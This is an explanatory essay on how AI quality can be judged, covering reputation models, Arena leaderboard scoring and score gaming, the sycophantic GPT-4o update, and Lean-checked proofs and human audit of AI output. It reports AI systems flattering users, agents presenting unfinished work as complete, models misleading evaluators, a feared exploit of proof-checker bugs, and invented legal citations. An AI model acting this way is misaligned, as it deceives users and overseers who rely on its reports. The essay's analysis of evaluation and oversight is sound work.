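Reputation can also corrupt the advice of an otherwise honest expert. In Ely and Välimäki's model (*Bad Reputation*, 2003), an expert's wish to look good today eliminates the entire benefit of the market.

Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and the other half need a tune-up. Nine in ten mechanics want to do the right repair, and the tenth replaces every engine. Later customers can see which repairs a mechanic has made but not whether the cars needed them. The right repair is worth $100 to a customer and the wrong one costs her $700, so she will hire a mechanic only if the chance that he is dishonest is below 25%.

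At first, the chance that the mechanic is dishonest is 10%. One engine replacement raises it to 18%, and a second raises it to 31%, which ends his business. A single tune-up proves he is honest, since dishonest mechanics never do them. So an honest mechanic who has just replaced one engine will, if he cares enough about his future, sell the next customer a useless tune-up even when she needs a new engine.

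Customers can foresee that a mechanic at 18% will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so they avoid him too. One engine replacement is then enough to lose a mechanic all his future customers, which gives him the same reason not to replace even his first customer's engine. That customer can foresee this, so nobody hires a mechanic, even though 90% of them are honest.

Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided if customers also have long-run objectives. The owner of a taxi fleet, for instance, might keep a mechanic through a run of engine replacements because she benefits from finding out whether he is good.

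A chatbot provider could face similar pressure. If users complain that a chatbot tells everyone to see a doctor, the provider may adjust it to tell more people to wait, including some with a lump who should not. A provider that fears a headline about a missed cancer may prefer a chatbot that recommends a biopsy to everyone. In both cases, the provider would be protecting its reputation in a way that harms some users.

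### How votes become a score

The best-known public reputation system for AI models is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026.

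Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score *R*. On the customary scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points to winning 52%. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

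The mathematics is sound, but the score can reflect only what voters noticed. If one model told the woman with the lump to wait and another told her to see a doctor this week, she could vote for the clearer or kinder answer but would have little idea which was right. Lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Arena has had separate leaderboards for fields such as medicine and law since November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These sort questions by subject but do not require voters to have expertise in it.

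### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

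To measure the benefit, they secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but a company that publishes only the best of many results benefits from the noise. If it entered 27 identical copies with margins of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

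How much companies gained in practice is disputed. The paper's simulation does not settle the question, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had set arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

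New votes remove luck, but a company still benefits from having picked the version that voters like best. Arena does not consider this a distortion. Its operators wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if private testing helps companies optimise for what millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair defence where users can judge the answer, as with a rewritten email. With medical advice, the version that voters prefer may be no more accurate than the others, or may even be less accurate.

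Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena replied that an AI judge scores this test, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Even if Arena is right, the result suggests that a company can raise its score on one kind of question without improving the model much elsewhere.

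The Llama 4 release also showed that a leaderboard score can belong to a different model from the one people can download under the same name. Meta had entered a version that Arena's operators, quoted in Willison (2025), called "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard only afterwards.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to publish a list of retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its model's score would be "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary after release. A company that shows a model on Arena before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and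 Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to stop. Outsiders may also find the results harder to check, because the 2025 policy promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, while Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises only "a fraction of the data". Arena's paid evaluation service now brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin, and its customers include the companies Arena ranks. This does not necessarily bias the scores, but Gujarat's auditors also depended on payments from the firms they assessed.

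### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI saw user approval diverge from quality in ChatGPT. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and users soon began posting examples of the model praising their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that had been limiting flattery. The new version had done well in the company's routine tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

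In one sense reputation worked here, because public ridicule got the update withdrawn within days. But the flattery was crude enough for users to notice. An update that made medical answers a little more reassuring and a little less accurate might have earned the same approval, and users would have had no obvious fault to publicize.

### Ratings with something behind them

A rating is more informative if it includes facts the user could not observe when she gave it, such as what happened later. A health service could ask patients a year after they consulted a chatbot whether a doctor had found anything serious. Single cases would prove little, because good advice can end badly. If serious delays followed 1% of consultations with one chatbot and 1.5% with another, the health service would need nearly 8,000 patients per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A family doctor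 would never see that many comparable patients, but a popular chatbot might have that many in a day. The patients would also have to be similar, since a chatbot that attracts sicker users will have worse outcomes even if its advice is better.

Computer logs provide facts sooner. According to its methodology, Arena's newer leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) combines users' approval with logged events such as failed commands and calls to nonexistent tools. Users' reactions alone would miss some failures, since agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index to detect this kind of deception and unauthorised actions. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions (Arena, 2026).

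Even recorded events need careful scoring. One of Arena's measures originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. This gave models that made many mistakes more chances to score, and gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time. Arena changed the formula in September 2026. Logs are also of little use for judging advice, because wrong medical advice about a lump, for example, does not produce an error message.

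Experts can judge such statements, so a rating could come from a few experts auditing a random sample of answers rather than from the impressions of many users. The sample would have to be large. If the experts found errors in 5% of 300 answers, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, too wide to distinguish that chatbot from one with an error rate of 7%.

A satisfied user who ran a task once also cannot report how consistently the system completes it. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows a substantial gap, for every model it covers, between solving a task at least once in several attempts and solving it every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

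### Certificates that few users understand

A provider with a high-quality AI could pay an independent body to certify it, but *AI as a Credence Good* shows why it might not. In the paper's model, two companies each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality AI. High quality costs more, and although the certificate is truthful, only some users can interpret it.

Suppose there are 1,000 users, the better AI costs $2 more per user to run, and the certificate costs $1,000. Users who understand the certificate will pay $6 more for the better AI, and the others will pay nothing extra. If 20% understand it, the provider earns an extra $4 from each of 200 users, or $800, which does not cover the certificate. Both companies therefore sell the low-quality AI, although serving everyone with the better one would produce a net benefit of $3,000. The extra earnings cover the certificate once 25%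 of users understand it.

According to the paper, standardising certificates helps because it lets more users reward quality. A minimum standard works directly but bluntly. Liability makes low quality more expensive for the provider, so the market is less likely to get stuck at low quality. The paper concludes that these policies are not interchangeable, since liability, for instance, would not help users read a certificate.

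The experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests that a simple label, in this case an accuracy score, can be enough to help people avoid poor AI systems. Without labels, participants used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly over ten rounds. The scores made up for a doubling in the number of poor systems. But the experimenters guaranteed that the scores were true, and accuracy on a particular task is easier to put on a label than the general quality of legal advice.

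### One name, many versions and many tasks

A repair shop reviewed last year probably still has the same owner, but an AI model can change completely while its name stays the same. Arena deals with this partly by listing dated versions and different reasoning settings separately. In March 2026, for example, it added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator because the plain name now referred to a newer one. In July, it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes cast since July 1. Someone who opens a chatbot app may see only the brand and not know which listing applies.

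A chatbot rating is most useful when it reflects whether the advice turned out to be good, but that also takes users the longest to learn. If they need a year to find out whether a chatbot's advice about a lump was good, the provider may have already retired the model they are rating. Tracking the provider's record over several releases would give users information that stays useful for longer, such as how often its new models turned out worse than it had claimed.

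But a provider's record mixes many tasks. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are about symptoms, and the share of good answers in those conversations falls from 90% to 50%. The overall share of good answers falls by only 0.8 percentage points, which a small improvement in writing emails could hide. Separate ratings for medicine, law and code would reveal the change if someone qualified judged the answers.

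Pooling does have the advantage of putting much more of a provider's future business at risk when it fails in one field. A scandal over medical advice can drive away customers who use the provider only for programming. How strongly this motivates the provider to prevent failures depends on how users learn about quality. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) finds that when buyers learn mainly through bad news, a firm's incentive to invest in quality grows with its reputation. A well-regarded provider then has the most reason to prevent failures that would become public, while an unknown reseller has little to lose. Neither has much reason to fix errors that users never discover.

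## Automated verification: the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ratings, audits and second opinions all depend on somebody noticing mistakes. For some kinds of work, a program can check every step, so the user doesn't need to be able to spot them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026. Mathematicians accepted it the next day, although nobody had read all 17 million lines.

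In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from some "trivial" ones that are easy to find. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below any given size can differ from the usual estimate. Maier adds that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. With so few true claims, even a referee who rarely accepted a false proof could accept more false proofs than true ones.

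Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. In a passage quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he says he guided the work to the right setting and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof exists only as code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need about 24 years to read it.

### How a small program can check a huge proof

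At the centre of Lean is a small program called the kernel, which compares each step of a proof with a fixed set of rules. A toy version needs only three rules, in which next(*n*) means the number after *n*:

1. *n* + 0 = *n*.
2. *n* + next(*m*) = next(*n* + *m*).
3. If a statement is true of 0, and is true of next(*n*) whenever it is true of *n*, then it is true of every number.

Suppose an author wants to prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every number. Rule 1 does not prove this, because it only covers a 0 on the right.

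| Line | Claim | Reason the author gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Rule 1, with 0 for *n* |
| 2 | Suppose 0 + *n* = *n* | Assumption |
| 3 | 0 + next(*n*) = next(0 + *n*) | Rule 2, with 0 for *n* and *n* for *m* |
| 4 | 0 + next(*n*) = next(*n*) | Line 3, replacing 0 + *n* with *n*, as line 2 allows |
| 5 | 0 + *n* = *n* for every number | Rule 3, from lines 1 to 4 |

To check line 3, the kernel puts 0 and *n* into rule 2 and compares the result, symbol by symbol, with what the author wrote. If the author had written 0 + next(*n*) = next(*n*) and still cited rule 2, the kernel would have rejected the line, even though the equation is true. It would have done so whether the author was careless or dishonest. The five lines also cover infinitely many numbers, which testing examples could never do.

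Lean's real rules are more general, but the principle is the same. Models trained to sound convincing misled human evaluators in the experiments described in the opening section, but a convincing style has no effect on the kernel's check. It also doesn't matter that Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude. For the theorem as stated, the proof is no longer a credence good, because a buyer can run the kernel before paying.

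The kernel's strictness used to make formal proofs very laborious to write, because mathematicians leave out steps that their colleagues can fill in, and the kernel requires every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

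### A day of checking

Other mathematicians began to check the Riemann proof as soon as Alpöge released it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted his results as they came in, and by the evening his page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), recorded the following:

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
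| 18:17 | Lean's kernel has rechecked every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepts the whole proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, another separate checker, accepts it after about 3 minutes and confirms that it proves the intended statements |
| 21:55 | lean4lean, a third, has accepted every file |

Some runs had not finished by then, and some had run into problems. Five files exceeded lean4lean's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one of the constructions in the proof. In both cases the checker withheld approval without rejecting the proof, which is what a checker should do when it cannot finish.

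Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reported the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). His second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and proved statements that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but they published what others need to repeat them, so readers don't have to rely on Claude's report of the results. On a fast machine with about 50 GB of memory, con-leche runs in a few minutes.

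On the afternoon of 21 November, the volunteers and developers behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and it expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

Another proof of the same result, credited to a human mathematician, appeared that week on the blog of the president of the American Mathematical Society. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) objected that the post implicitly lent the proof the president's authority. Readers of an ordinary proof often have to rely on who vouches for it, at least until experts have worked through the details, but readers of Alpöge's proof could rely on the kernel's check.

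### What people still had to check

The kernel shows that a proof proves the statement in the file. People must judge whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the release, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean omits the condition that the numbers are positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

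A slip like that causes little lasting harm, since nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually find out why. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If somebody had typed "*n* is at least 3 and at most 2", no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a proof of a line or two.

The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version gets an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that the first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis overlooked this. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, making the formal statement trivially false. Two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The value turned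 out to be about −0.977, so the original wording was harmless, but the statement now excludes the point explicitly.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the nineteen lines of statements and the list of axioms, which are all a person has to read to know what the release proves. The line stating the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed, and experts had checked it closely. This is a useful safeguard, because an author who writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that suits the proof. Alpöge's release did supply its own wording for three further theorems, which extend the result to a family of related functions. In two of them, replacing a "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would include actual zeros off the critical line and make the statement false.

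The code might redefine a term somewhere in its 17 million lines, so somebody also has to check that the theorem at the end is still the one at the beginning. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Other statements take far more reading to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, the definitions that matter for its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and nobody had yet claimed to have checked all of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since most mistakes would have made it false. But this does not rule out a mistake that made the statement easier to prove.

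The words "checked in Lean" can also refer to something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who took the presence of code as proof of the main theorem would have been wrong in those cases.

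The second thing to check is the list of axioms, the statements that a proof assumes without proving. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because it checks only the steps. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. For this proof, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians use routinely.

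The third is the checking software. A bug in its kernel could let it accept a false proof, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless asked to.

### Why it helps to check the same proof again

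Checking a proof with several kernels adds more assurance than having several AI models review it, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Different people wrote the kernels in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. Running another check also takes less effort than consulting a second surgeon.

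The kernels share Lean's logic, so if that logic contained a contradiction, they could all accept the same false proof. Breitner wrote con-leche partly to address this. It comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Most of modern mathematics already relies on set theory, so this assumption requires little extra trust.

Rechecking the proof with more kernels cannot catch a badly worded theorem statement. If the nineteen lines had stated the wrong theorem, every kernel would still have accepted a correct proof of it. The only useful second check is for another person to read those lines.

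On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. The rewrite follows the original argument, so it is not an independent proof, but it is much quicker to read. At ten seconds a line, the reading time falls from 24 years to about five weeks, although ten seconds is not long enough to understand much.

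### A proof that nobody understands yet

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than knowing that the theorem is true. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

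De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and propose counting an argument as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn something from it. This seems too strict. Mathematicians have shown many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and the conclusions of those results now hold, whether or not anybody understands why. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that the kernel's approval does not explain why the hypothesis is true.

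By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide to the proof with the help of three AI tools. The draft covers only the zeta function. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it yet proves outright. Persiflage, who often tells students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is not a race, responded to the result with "Amazing!" and looks forward to learning how it works.

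How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the proof is for. Someone who needs a program that will not crash does not need to understand why it won't, as long as the guarantee holds.

### Proofs about software

A proof can show that a program meets an exact specification, just as it can show that a theorem follows from axioms. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of zlib, a widely used data compression library. An AI rewrote zlib in Lean, and its version passed the usual tests. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than about a billion bytes returns exactly the original.

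That is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, which is the purpose of the program. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or whether other people's software can open the files. A user who heard only that the code had a machine-checked proof might reasonably assume that the proof covered all three.

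In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported the largest project of this kind so far. Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries and along the way found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OSS-Fuzz looks for crashes by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs.

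Each library already had a small test program that passes an input to the library's functions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software turned these test programs into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them. The proofs are long, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

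Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, a library that parses XML. It sometimes had to repair a library before it could prove anything about it. The specifications came from existing tests, so Claude could not choose an easy goal, just as Alpöge did not write Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

The guarantee has definite limits:

- It covers failures such as memory errors, which attackers often exploit. A library could be free of them and still calculate the wrong result.
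- It applies to the test programs, so it says nothing about functions that they never call.
- It holds for programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V chips, and for inputs up to the size limit.

Claude proved that the version of zlib in the Linux operating system follows the published standard for the format, a result closer to full correctness.

The proofs concern the compiled code, the instructions the chip carries out, whereas many other projects leave a gap between the code they prove correct and the code that runs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude restate one of the company's own software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections to the real code. But a proof about a restatement shows only that the restatement is correct, and the original may behave differently. Tolmach and Klaus work for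 a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that the job still needs experts, but their main point, that deciding what to prove becomes the hard part as AI makes proofs easier to produce, still holds.

### When there are only tests

Most software has no formal specification. Programmers test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Like an audit, this checks only a sample, so it can easily miss the rare failures that an attacker will look for.

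METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human judgement in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's reviewers examined a sample of the work and found none that was ready to use as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make even the code that had passed ready to use, on tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

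In a follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Without being told, the maintainers also reviewed some human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After allowing for this inconsistency, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

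Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and newer models write better code. Still, tests with this record are a weak way to find code that maintainers would accept, because maintainers would reject half of what passes. The maintainers' 68% is a reason to be cautious about human review too, since reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with one another.

A formal proof would not have closed this gap. Some of the rejected changes broke something, and a good enough specification might have caught those. But maintainers also reject code that is confusing or does not fit the rest of the project, and nobody has exactly defined either fault.

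### Advice without a specification

More reliable checks usually apply to fewer kinds of output. A proof kernel almost never accepts a false proof, but it requires an exact statement of the claim being proved. Tests require only some examples with known answers, and an AI judge requires only a question, but bad work passes either one more easily.

There is no exact standard for judging the advice to wait six weeks with a lump under the arm. A health service could write part of one, such as a rule that anyone whose lump is growing or has lasted more than a certain number of weeks must see a doctor. A program could then confirm with certainty that the chatbot had applied the rule to what the woman typed. It could not check whether the rule was good or whether she had described the lump correctly. If she forgot to mention that the lump was growing, the program would approve the wrong advice.

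Software can likewise check only part of a contract. It can confirm that every defined term has a definition and every cross-reference points to an existing provision, and look up whether a cited case exists. These checks are worth having because they take little effort and catch errors that tired readers miss. A lawyer still has to judge whether the contract protects the client, because that depends on what the client wants and what the other side might do.

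## Human audit: doctors, lawyers and researchers checking AI work

When no program can check an AI system's output, a professional usually makes the final judgment. Doctors sign notes that the system drafted, lawyers sign its briefs, and senior researchers decide which of its proposals to pursue. In this process, called human audit, a person with relevant expertise examines the output. Human audit needs no specification, so it can in principle catch any kind of error. To measure how many errors it catches in practice, researchers give people outputs with known errors.

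### Doctors who read flawed advice

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted the position that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) contrasts this position with two studies from the same year as the paper.

In a study published in npj Digital Medicine, junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They caught 15.8% of the hallucinations (false statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians caught none. The clinicians as a group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

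A checker with that record lowers the error rate only slightly. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, these clinicians would catch about 16. Even if they never rejected a correct answer, 8.6% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. GPT-4o is an old model and experienced doctors may be more alert, so the figure can't be used to predict how well a hospital's senior staff would do. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to spot.

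The second study, in NEJM AI, was a randomised trial with physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who saw error-prone recommendations from a language model had an accuracy of 76%, compared with 90% in the control group. If half of the recommendations were wrong and the other half did no harm, accuracy on the flawed half would have fallen by 28 points. The investigators attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and neglect evidence against it. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial shows that the bias persists after training, but not whether training reduces it.

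Making the physician responsible gives her a reason to look harder, which helps her catch errors that closer checking would reveal. If she still cannot see an error, the rule only determines who answers for the harm. The clinicians' indifference to the stakes suggests that many of their misses were errors they could not have seen even with more effort, but this evidence is weak because nobody's health was at risk in the simulation.

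Checking more thoroughly also takes time. Ashoo divides the work into checking that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all of them together and suits the patient. Suppose a doctor would need 30 minutes to research a question herself. Looking up the sources of an AI answer takes her 3 minutes, so she saves 27. A full check might take 25 minutes and save only 5. A busy doctor will be tempted to stop after looking up the sources, but an answer can pass that check and still be wrong for the patient.

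### Invented cases in court

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist. Lawyers can catch this error very easily, since anyone with a legal database can look up a case in about a minute. Yet by November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions about invented cases in his public database. The true number of incidents is higher, because the database covers only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

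The best-known sanction came early, in Mata v. Avianca, where a passenger sued the airline in New York because a serving cart had struck his knee. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find the cases. When the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and been told that it was. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, had not read any of the cases. Judge Kevin Castel found that six did not exist. In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He punished them largely because they stood by the cases after Avianca questioned them.

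Schwartz told the court that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. Two years later, few lawyers could offer that excuse, but filings with invented cases continued. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco ruled on invented citations in Johnson v. Dunn, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama. One of the defence lawyers had added them using ChatGPT, and two colleagues named on the filings had not checked them. Manasco reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not enough to deter lawyers, given how many earlier cases there had been. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and ordered them to give her decision to their clients and to the judges in their other pending cases.

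Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, which helps explain why a small fine achieves so little. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer charges $300 an hour. Looking up the cases takes 20 minutes, so she saves $100 by not doing it. If 2% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and the judge or the other side notices 80% of those, a $5,000 fine costs her an average of $80 per unchecked brief. The fine would have to exceed $6,250 to make checking worthwhile. It has to be this large because courts impose it for the invented case rather than the skipped check, and 98% of unchecked briefs contain no invented case.

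Better models further weaken the incentive to check. If only 0.2% of unchecked briefs contained an invented case, the fine would have to exceed $62,500 to make checking worthwhile. Bad publicity probably hurts a lawyer more than the fine does, and Manasco made use of that in the order. But publicity only deters a lawyer who thinks of it before filing, when the draft looks fine and a colleague has probably checked it already.

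Some courts have responded with certification requirements. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against legal databases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature already certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A second certificate reminds her of this duty and makes it harder to plead ignorance, but she can sign it just as easily without doing the work, and she is no more likely to be caught.

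A court could have software look up every citation on the day a brief arrives. This would catch nearly all invented cases, but it would miss real cases that don't support the lawyer's point. The other side would still have to read the cited cases to find those errors. Charlotin's count may therefore reflect how easily courts detect invented cases more than which AI errors do the most damage in court.

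Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The government had already accepted and published the report.

Many people who take AI legal advice to court have no lawyer to check it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 accounts of using AI for a real legal problem, posted on Reddit, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the writers had compared several models or asked the forum before acting. Far more accounts mentioned no checking. Some of those writers may have checked without saying so, but Owens and colleagues find that people acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them.

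They also point out that a lawyer who gives bad advice may be liable for damages, while a model may bear no responsibility, so the user has to check the advice and bears the risk if it is wrong. Telling these users to consult a professional is not much help, because low-income Americans receive no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a 2022 report that Owens and colleagues cite.

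### When supervision is only deference

Most experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do belong to a field called scalable oversight. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without its help. The researchers attributed the improvement to strategies such as cross-examining the model.

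In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the benefit. On a test of factual knowledge, people who reached the right answer sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got it wrong sent 5.6. People did best on questions where they sent no messages. This suggests that they answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Long conversations may not have done any harm, since people presumably send more messages about questions they find hard, but they did not make up for the difficulty.

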